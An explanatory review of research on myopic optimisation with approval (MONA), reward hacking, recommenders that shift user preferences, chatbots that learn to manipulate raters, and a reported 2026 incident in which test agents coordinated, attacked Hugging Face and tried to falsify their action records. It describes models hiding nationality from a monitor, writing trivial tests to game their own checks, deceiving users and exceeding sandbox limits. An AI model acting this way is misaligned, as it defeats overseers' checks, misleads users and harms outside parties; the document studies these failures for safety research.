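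To simulate an overseer, Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy under the intended reward and used its value function as approval. Blocking the camera doesn't increase the intended reward this policy can expect, so the agent gets no extra approval for doing it. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, while an agent trained to maximise its whole return blocked the camera.

The researchers then tried intermediate cases in which the agent optimises its own rewards over a fixed number of moves and relies on the forecast for what follows. Exploits became more common as this horizon grew from 1 towards 50. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that they appear first from starting positions where the exploit takes the fewest moves to yield reward. A shorter horizon limits the damage from a faulty reward, much as a safe horizon does for an inaccurate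 world model.

Adding random noise to the forecasts simulates a worse overseer. A useful move typically brings the safe policy one move closer to finishing, so the forecasts for neighbouring positions differ by only about 0.01 or 0.02. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, one of the levels tested, easily hides such differences, and an agent that looks one move ahead then often fails at the task. Looking further ahead helps because the agent's plan can then include the actual reward of 1 for a box.

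Even when the overseer's forecasts were very noisy, Farquhar and colleagues could find a horizon that gave strong performance without exploits. Lindner recalled a range of roughly 5 to 15 moves. Noise raises the lower end of this range because the agent must look further ahead to make up for poor forecasts, but it barely changes the upper end because the exploit still takes about as many moves.

With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the exploit better than with very noisy approval, so a bad overseer can be worse for safety than none. Lindner acknowledged that random noise is a mild test. A subtle exploit needs several unusual moves, and random errors are unlikely to favour all of them. An overseer who consistently overrates one kind of preparatory move could do more harm.

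In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before exploits appeared. A designer would rarely know how complicated the easiest exploit is, so they would have to be cautious and choose a short horizon.

A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths of three steps each. One path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with a total reward of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. Lindner said their attempts to prove a general guarantee had failed because of this example, since any proof would have to assume that very bad plans rarely start well.

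The basic comparison gave the same result with neural networks and PPO, a standard training algorithm, over ten runs of each method. Ordinary training again led to a blocked camera and MONA to the intended behaviour. In a further test, MONA training started from a network that always used the exploit. The network unlearned the exploit in about as many updates as a new network needed to learn the task. MONA also changes what an agent tries during training, so an agent trained from scratch might avoid an exploit only because it never came across it. In this test the agent already knew the exploit, and the change in incentives was enough to remove it.

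### Writing tests, then writing code

In the second test case, a language model receives a programming problem in plain English. It writes ten tests in its first step and code in its second. A separate, unchanging copy of the model judges whether each test is valid and correct, but is not told to check whether the tests cover the whole problem. The code's reward is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character. The test case imitates the situation of a developer who has to rely partly on an AI system to measure that system's own performance.

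The judge's score counts for only a tenth as much as the share of tests passed. Suppose honest tests lead to a 300-character program that passes nine out of ten, for a code reward of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 after the length penalty. Trivial tests might allow a 40-character program that passes all ten, for 1.00 − 0.08 = 0.92. The trivial tests then gain 0.62 in code reward and lose at most 0.1 in the first step, so ordinary training favours them even if the judge gives them zero. Under MONA, the code's reward has no influence on how the model learns to write tests, so it can't make up for a low score from the judge.

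Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and ran each method with ten random seeds. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether training passed the second step's reward back to the first. The researchers measured the code's true quality with separate, high-quality tests that were not used in training.

Ordinary training earned higher measured reward, but the resulting code did worse on the separate tests. After 300 to 400 updates, both models were writing better code, but the ordinarily trained model already tended to write narrower tests. After about 500, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. Later the model settled on programs that returned a constant. The MONA model kept improving throughout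 training, and its program for the same problem sorted the list.

The experiment varied only how rewards passed between steps, so it is strong evidence that this caused the exploit. It is weaker evidence about why the MONA model wrote good tests. Filan pointed out that a judge that assesses only correctness would give easy and thorough tests the same score, so MONA would not favor the thorough ones. Lindner agreed that the result would then depend on the model's initial habits. He thought the actual judge also favored thorough tests somewhat, despite its instructions, and said the experiments hadn't included a reward for correctness alone.

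He defended this by saying that a human overseer would probably react the same way, finding ten identical tests strange without being able to say what was wrong. That is plausible for exploits this crude. But his defence also means that MONA requires the overseer to rate honest preparation at least slightly above preparation for an exploit.

The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is also old. It had already been trained so much on similar problems that Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve. They believe this affected learning in subtle ways. A current model might find the same exploit sooner under ordinary training. It might also be better at misleading the judge within a single step, which MONA does not prevent.

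### Loan decisions under a monitor

The third test case uses the same model to decide on invented loan applications. In the first step it summarises an application, and in the second it accepts or rejects the applicant using only the summary. The designers don't want nationality to influence the decision, so a monitor penalises any reference to it in the summary. But in the data they constructed, nationality predicts the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

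Over five seeds, ordinary training produced nearly perfect scores, which should be impossible without information about nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality, and its summaries must have conveyed that information without the monitor detecting it. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

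An accident in the experiments suggests that the penalty didn't teach the model to hide its use of nationality. In one run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still used nationality without openly mentioning it. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it learned. The result therefore shows that a monitor can miss a dependence that training has produced, but not that the monitor caused the concealment.

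The MONA model was not rewarded for writing useful summaries, yet it made good decisions from them. Lindner attributes this partly to the applications being short, which let the model repeat nearly everything relevant. If the applications were long and the summaries had a length limit, he would expect worse decisions unless the overseer also rewarded useful summaries. The test case is therefore stronger evidence that MONA removes an incentive than that the overseer's approval provides foresight.

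Filan asked why the second step didn't learn to use any trace of nationality left in the summaries by accident, since MONA rewards that step for correct decisions. Lindner guessed that the training wasn't strong enough, and thought the step might still learn to do this under stronger optimisation.

### When approval comes from outcomes

An overseer might forecast the result of an action by simulating it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. For each summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the overseer's approval of the summary. The model still learned from one step at a time and had no incentive to cooperate with its own future decisions. Even so, it soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to base its decisions on nationality.

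The simulation had turned a two-step exploit into a one-step exploit. A summary that conveyed nationality led to better decisions in the simulation, and those decisions immediately raised the summary's approval. The causal diagram now has a path from the summary through the simulated decision to approval, so the agent has a control incentive on the simulated outcome. The theorem still rules out an incentive on later events in the real episode.

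Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to arrive at approval, from the safest to one that amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| The overseer forecasts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Gives no credit for plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Gives too little credit to good plans that the overseer can't follow |
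| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or research team, makes the forecast | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from an exploit |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and the result becomes approval | The agent's action may steer the overseer into completing an exploit unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Approval rewards any exploit that works in the simulator |
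| The agent finishes the task in reality | The method is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used that kind of approval in their main experiments. They base the order on argument, since they tested only a few points on this range and left the rest to future work.

The third option shows that better forecasts aren't always safer. Traders in a market on loan outcomes might notice that a summary reveals nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then learn from the market price that the summary is good, but not why. In Filan's generalisation, an overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff of an exploit gives no approval for it, and one who sees both the payoff and how it comes about disapproves. The danger is an overseer who foresees the payoff but misunderstands how it comes about.

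Filan raised with Lindner an argument against myopic training from a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo. In the example, an AI system is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest. If the overseer imagines a book that sells well, without realising that it will be propaganda, they approve the first step of a plan that they would reject if they understood it. Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under MONA, but argued that training would be unlikely to produce it, because each small change along the way would have to look better to the overseer than honest work.

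Filan replied with a case where small changes would be enough. An AI system that makes chemicals discovers one by chance that leaves its overseer slightly woozy and inclined to approve. If the overseer foresees this future approval and takes it as a good sign, each slightly stronger version earns more reward. Lindner didn't object to the logic. He said the outcome had leaked into the approval, and that they had no general method for preventing such leaks.

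### Learned approval

In the camera experiments, approval came from an exact calculation that used the intended reward, which a real designer doesn't have. Heath (2026), an independent researcher, replaced this calculation with a learned forecast in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. The forecast used two simple classifiers trained on records of behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it would lead to the exploit. Approval was the first probability minus the second.

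The next table compares the best run with calibrated learned approval with figures for the original methods, which Heath took from the data Farquhar and colleagues released.

| Training | Exploit | Intended behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's pilot | 0.0% | 11.9% |

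The first two rows confirm that the released data match the published claim, but they aren't an independent replication, because Heath didn't retrain the agents. In the third row, the agent presumably failed the task in most of the remaining 88% of cases. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance to push in two, so the absence of exploits is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

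The pilots were also very small, lasting between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The best run had 1,536 steps, enough for only about 31 full-length episodes if each step is one move in the grid. Most settings were run only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary by chance. Heath discloses that language-model agents did part of the work, but the code and outputs are public.

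Heath suggests that the low success rate reflects too little training, but also says that the learned approval may have been too weak a signal to teach any coherent behaviour. Longer runs could produce competent agents or bring the exploit back. An experiment could distinguish safety from incompetence only if the MONA agent learned the task and an ordinary agent found the exploit with the same amount of training.

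### Limits and the authors' replies

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that fit into one step. In the test-writing task, the model sometimes wrote code that listed the input of every test and returned the expected answer for each. A penalty for long programs, which is separate from MONA, removed the incentive to do this. In a post about their paper, Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step exploits are easier to spot and usually less harmful, because one step gives the agent less scope to affect the world. They present this argument only as plausible, and their experiments don't test it.

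The argument also depends on the size of a step. The recommended step is the largest one that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than the agent would need to cause unacceptable harm. Lindner gives the example of judging a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. For a much more capable system, the safe step might be very short, and nobody knows how short.

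A commenter on the post asked whether an agent trained this way to use a computer would just learn actions that look good to its judges and get nothing done. The authors replied that an overseer's occasional mistakes can leave the agent somewhat inefficient but still useful. If the agent is booking a restaurant table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, the overseer can see the mistake at the next step and approve going back. For such tasks, the authors would even let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which seems safe to them and would prevent many simple errors. This answer is convincing for visible, reversible mistakes, but less so for an overseer with a lasting bias.

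An agent can also reach a multi-step exploit by luck. The first steps may happen to look good for other reasons, and once the agent is close enough to the payoff, the last step is attractive by itself. Farquhar and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, but they think it is much less dangerous than training that searches for exploits, since few plans that turn out badly in the long run look best to the overseer at every step. That seems reasonable when the overseer and agent understand the task about equally well, but the corridor with approval in proxy points shows how a consistent error in the forecast can lead to an exploit without any search.

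Removing an incentive also doesn't remove a goal that the model already has. A language model may acquire goals before this stage of training, or goals that differ from its reward. It could then work out that some action now will commit its later behaviour to those goals. MONA wouldn't reinforce this plan for the reward it brings later, but the plan might survive if each step earned enough approval. Farquhar and colleagues call this a reasonable concern, which they trace largely to Ngo's essay, and reply only that they don't think it is bound to happen.

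The remaining limit is that the method loses good plans that no overseer foresees. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, but it proved brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Filan, who follows computer Go, disputed the example. He recalled that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a panel of professionals might have approved it. Some opening moves that Go programs later discovered would have been harder for a panel to approve, because players had to look about ten moves ahead to see their point.

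Lindner replied that judging a plan is easier than inventing it. He often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself, and he expects that an agent trained on such judgements could become a much better researcher than its overseer. Another commenter asked why the overseer shouldn't choose the actions itself. The authors pointed out that the MONA model's true performance rose during training in both language-model experiments. In the loan task, the model and its monitor started out as the same model, so the gain didn't come from copying a stronger one. The evidence from the test-writing task is weaker, because only the agent had instructions to program badly.

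It is still unknown how much MONA reduces performance on ordinary tasks. It did better than ordinary training by the true measure in the test-writing task, but Farquhar and colleagues had designed that task so that an exploit would increase reward. They also tried a task in which two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary training to teach the models to collude. The models experimented with collusion but went back to competing, just as they did under MONA, so there was no exploit for MONA to prevent. The team had first tried more realistic tasks, without success, because ordinary training over several steps was hard to get working with language models at the time.

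Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They would first improve monitoring for exploits, and reserve MONA for systems whose exploits people can no longer expect to notice, or for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. To measure how much performance MONA gives up, Filan proposed training a Go program on approval based on a strong amateur's estimate of each position. Because the true reward in Go is winning, the experiment would show how far such a program can surpass its overseer and how far it falls short of a program trained to win.

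## Systems that can change their users or their own evaluation

In the camera gridworld, the agent gained by blocking the sensor that would have ended its episode. A recommender can similarly gain by changing what its users want, and a language model can gain by studying or altering the test that will grade it. These actions earn little or nothing by themselves, but they change the people or tests that supply later rewards.

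Suppose a recommender earns 1 for every click. One user clicks on half of all gardening articles. At first they click on only 30% of articles about a political scandal, but after being shown ten, they develop a craving and click on 80% from then on. Each of the first ten scandal articles earns 0.2 fewer clicks on average than a gardening article, so a myopic recommender keeps showing gardening. A far-sighted recommender with discount factor γ does better with the scandal if 0.3 + 0.5γ¹⁰ is more than 0.5, which is true when γ is above about 0.91. The reward counts only clicks, so it doesn't measure whether the user would have wanted the change.

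A trained system that takes a detour like this may have learned to maximise long-run return, but there are at least two other explanations. These explanations can combine, since training can also reward planning.

| Explanation | Source of the behaviour | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return maximisation | Training credited the detour with the rewards that followed | Similar detours earned more in training, and the behaviour disappears if training cuts off later rewards |
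| Habit | Training rewarded something similar, which carried over | The behaviour persists where it can't bring any reward |
| Plan | The model worked out from its instructions that the detour would help | The behaviour changes with the instructions and appears in models that never practised it |

### Hidden incentives in a myopic learner

A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modeling its users better or by making them more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. They call an incentive *hidden* if causing the shift would improve performance but the learner behaves as if it wouldn't. Myopic training is one way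 to hide the incentive, and they studied how easily this protection fails.

Their "unit tests" are tasks so simple that a learner should use the shortcut if its training gives it any reason to. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so predicting zero for both gives the smallest expected error. But if its prediction for one particular number exceeds 0.5, the other number is exactly zero on the next round. If the other number normally has a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes 1 from the next round's.

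In the other test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next round. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore always defect. Defecting counts as passing, because cooperating means giving up immediate reward to change one's own future inputs.

Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, supposedly myopic agents often cooperated, even though the reward function was the same and γ was still 0.

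An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability p earns an average of p/2 − 1/2 per round, because it benefits from its own earlier cooperation. It therefore earns −1/2 if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. Training within each agent lowers p, but selection between agents favours a high p. More frequent selection and larger populations both led to more failures.

Population-based training failed even when it selected after every round, so a longer horizon isn't the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation: an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so its reward is probably higher. Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop failed in the same way in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. While such an agent mostly defects, its estimate for defecting reflects the −1/2 it receives when it also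 defected the round before. Its estimate for cooperating may still date from a period when it mostly cooperated and received 0. The agent can therefore estimate that defecting is no better, even though defecting always gives half a point more.

Setting γ to 0 in the code therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, and the same caution applies to myopic training with approval. A company might train its recommender on single clicks but keep whichever version produces the most use over a month, which would also be an outer loop.

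As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner gives up immediate reward to improve its surroundings, another learner gets the benefit. In the unit tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten agents and selection after every round, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

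Context swapping didn't work in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of news recommendation. In the simulation, showing an article raises the user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see use the service less. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below that, so a test on weak learners could miss the effect. The researchers built the shifts into the simulation, so it can't show how much real services change people. But it is good evidence that an outer loop can increase the change. Here the selection process, rather than the learner's own training rule, is maximising long-run performance.

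### Preferences that move under a far-sighted recommender

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared myopic and far-sighted recommenders. Each simulated user's preferences correspond to a direction on a circle. The user picks an item from each recommended list, and their preferences then drift towards those they expect future lists to satisfy. Users choose less randomly in two regions of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there.

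Carroll and colleagues scored the chosen items in three ways: by the user's preferences at the time, the user's original preferences, and the "natural" preferences the user would have developed if shown random lists. The penalised recommenders trained on all three scores, weighted equally, while the others trained only on engagement at the time.

| Recommender | Engagement at the time | By original preferences | By "natural" preferences | Sum |
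| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender got more engagement by moving nearly all users' preferences to the same region. The users' eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. The two recommenders differ only in how far ahead they optimise, so the far-sighted one's larger shift is strong evidence of return maximisation.

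The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, yet it is about 30%. The penalty also discourages changes that a user would welcome, such as coming to enjoy a new kind of music. Carroll and colleagues accept this for the sake of caution, since they have no measure of which changes are good.

A real platform can't observe preferences, so they also trained a network on 7,500 recorded histories of simulated users to predict how preferences would change. They then used this network to train far-sighted recommenders. For the unpenalised recommender, the total score estimated with the network was 7.17, while the true total was 3.36. For the penalised one, the estimate was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. The estimates ranked the two correctly, but the estimate for the unpenalised recommender was more than double the true total,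 which resembles what happens when an agent exploits a faulty world model.

Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that real settings may differ. A long horizon can also improve what users see. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) describes "Choc" items, which attract clicks now but reduce engagement over time, and "Kale" items, which do the reverse. A myopic recommender serves Choc, while a far-sighted one has reason to serve Kale. The far-sighted recommender may struggle to learn this, because satisfaction changes slowly and a little noise makes the Q values of the two kinds practically indistinguishable. Whether a longer horizon helps users depends on whether they would endorse the content that keeps them coming back.

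### Long-term engagement in deployed recommenders

Spotify uses a recommender of this kind in several parts of its app. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes the method, which promotes items likely to become lasting listening habits. In tests involving tens of millions of users, habitual listening to the recommended items rose greatly and overall measures of app use improved. The declared purpose is to change users' habits. A new habit may mean that someone has found a podcast they love, but listening data alone can't show whether they are glad of it.

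Other developers have similar reasons to optimise for long-term results. *RecoMind* (2025) argues that optimising immediate responses can make recommendations repetitive and narrow, but warns that moving a production system to reinforcement learning is costly and risky. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender trained on the discounted return of a whole session. On recorded data, it had the best estimated long-term results, with only a modest loss on standard accuracy measures. It also seemed less prone than one ordinary method to suggest items with bad long-term effects.

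The choice of measure is a bigger worry than the time horizon. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) measures long-term satisfaction by interaction length and total reward. By that standard, the user who craves scandal counts as more satisfied than the one who reads about gardening.

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that no one had yet measured how much recommenders influence users' preferences in undesirable ways in practice. Engagement figures can't measure this, because they rise both when a recommender finds better content and when it changes the user. A platform could separate the two by randomly assigning users to a myopic or a far-sighted recommender for some months, then showing both groups the same random lists. Differences in what they choose would show how much the recommenders had changed them. The platform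 would still have to ask users whether they welcomed the change.

### Language models trained on users' ratings

A chatbot trained on its users' thumbs up or down can also increase its reward by manipulating those users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In a therapy task, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted to hear this. In a booking task, when a tool failed without the user seeing it, the model learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip. It also learned to agree with extreme political views.

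These are mostly single-step hacks, but in a fourth task the reward is delayed. A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and acts on the advice. In the simulation the experience is pleasant, and the user rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the harmful consequences, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and the conversation lasts only two turns. They also tried training over up to ten steps, but the training was so unstable that harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. That result is little evidence of what a better long-horizon method would do.

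The model could also confine its harmful behaviour to a small group. Suppose 98% of users reward sound advice and 2% reward encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, while one that encourages the 2% and gives the rest sound advice gets 100%. In the experiments, the model learned to identify such users from cues in their descriptions, such as signs of gullibility, and behaved well with everybody else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were no different from the original model's.

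Neither safeguard that Williams and colleagues tried was reliable. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harm but improved the benchmark scores, which could give false reassurance. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect.

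Reward caused the behaviour, since the original model rarely acted this way and the instructions didn't change. But the model also behaved harmfully on tasks it hadn't trained on, so part of what it learned was a habit. When the researchers let it reason before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing. A model's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of how it acquired a behaviour.

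### Agents that study or tamper with their tests

Wang and colleagues classify exploits by their target. Some only adjust the style of an answer, while the most serious manipulate the judge or interfere with tests, logs and tools. In a version of the habit explanation, they suggest that rewarding minor shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this approach then carries over to new tasks.

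The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented dozens of real incidents across all the major AI companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades the severity of incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to avoid detection, but these grades don't identify causes.

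The best-documented case comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on a benchmark that asks them to attack a program through one specified weakness. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early accounts said the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

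The benchmark gave these agents a strong incentive to fool the scorer. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken in the intended way, and the agents involved had usually received one of these impossible tasks. An honest attempt at such a task earns nothing, so any plan with some chance of fooling the scorer has a higher expected return. With γ = 1, taking longer to carry out the plan doesn't reduce that return.

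Yet the detour was far from optimal. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. They didn't simply submit it because they had read the paper on the benchmark and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answer and passed. Instead they spent days working on ways to pass the expected check by deception, including ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small trials of such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts.

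The agents' behavior looks more like a plan based on a false belief than a policy that training had tuned to the actual scorer. The agents had been warned in their instructions that other methods of attack would fail, and they discussed the scorer at length in their recorded reasoning. Their behavior doesn't settle the dispute over whether agents pursue reward, because passing the test was also their assigned task.

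Maximising their own return can't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt but would give the others information. These volunteers had little to lose, because the organisers recruited agents that were nearly out of time or believed they could no longer pass, but they also gained nothing by volunteering. Another agent cancelled an experiment because it judged the risk to its own task too great.

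The agents may have cooperated out of habit. A researcher pointed out to METR that training had taught them to collaborate in certain situations, and OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong post about the investigation, describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and took no part.

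The evidence has limits. METR's investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on other AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions.

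The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. OpenAI could study this by using its training records to compare attempts at the same task with and without a message board. If the attempts that used one received more reward, training would have tended to strengthen the behaviour. Impossible tasks in the training data would be especially informative, because any success on them must have come from cheating.

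Further experiments could separate the explanations more directly. If the model already behaves the same way before reinforcement learning, reward from that stage isn't necessary for the behavior. If agents learn that the scorer checks only the answer, those that investigate it as part of a plan should submit at once, while those that do so out of habit might continue. Retraining the agent so that later rewards don't reinforce earlier actions, as Farquhar and colleagues did in their test-writing task, would show whether those rewards had taught it to investigate the scorer before submitting.

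*BAITBENCH* (2026) uses one part of this approach. It gives seven coding agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, under two sets of instructions. In one set, the only stated goal is a high score, with no mention of validity or reward hacking. Comparing results under the two sets can show how much the wording affects the agents' use of shortcuts, but not whether training had rewarded such shortcuts.

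Even the test of wording would be difficult to run for the July incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI told METR that it had since deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it. METR's investigators could therefore read what the agents had written but couldn't rerun the model under different conditions.
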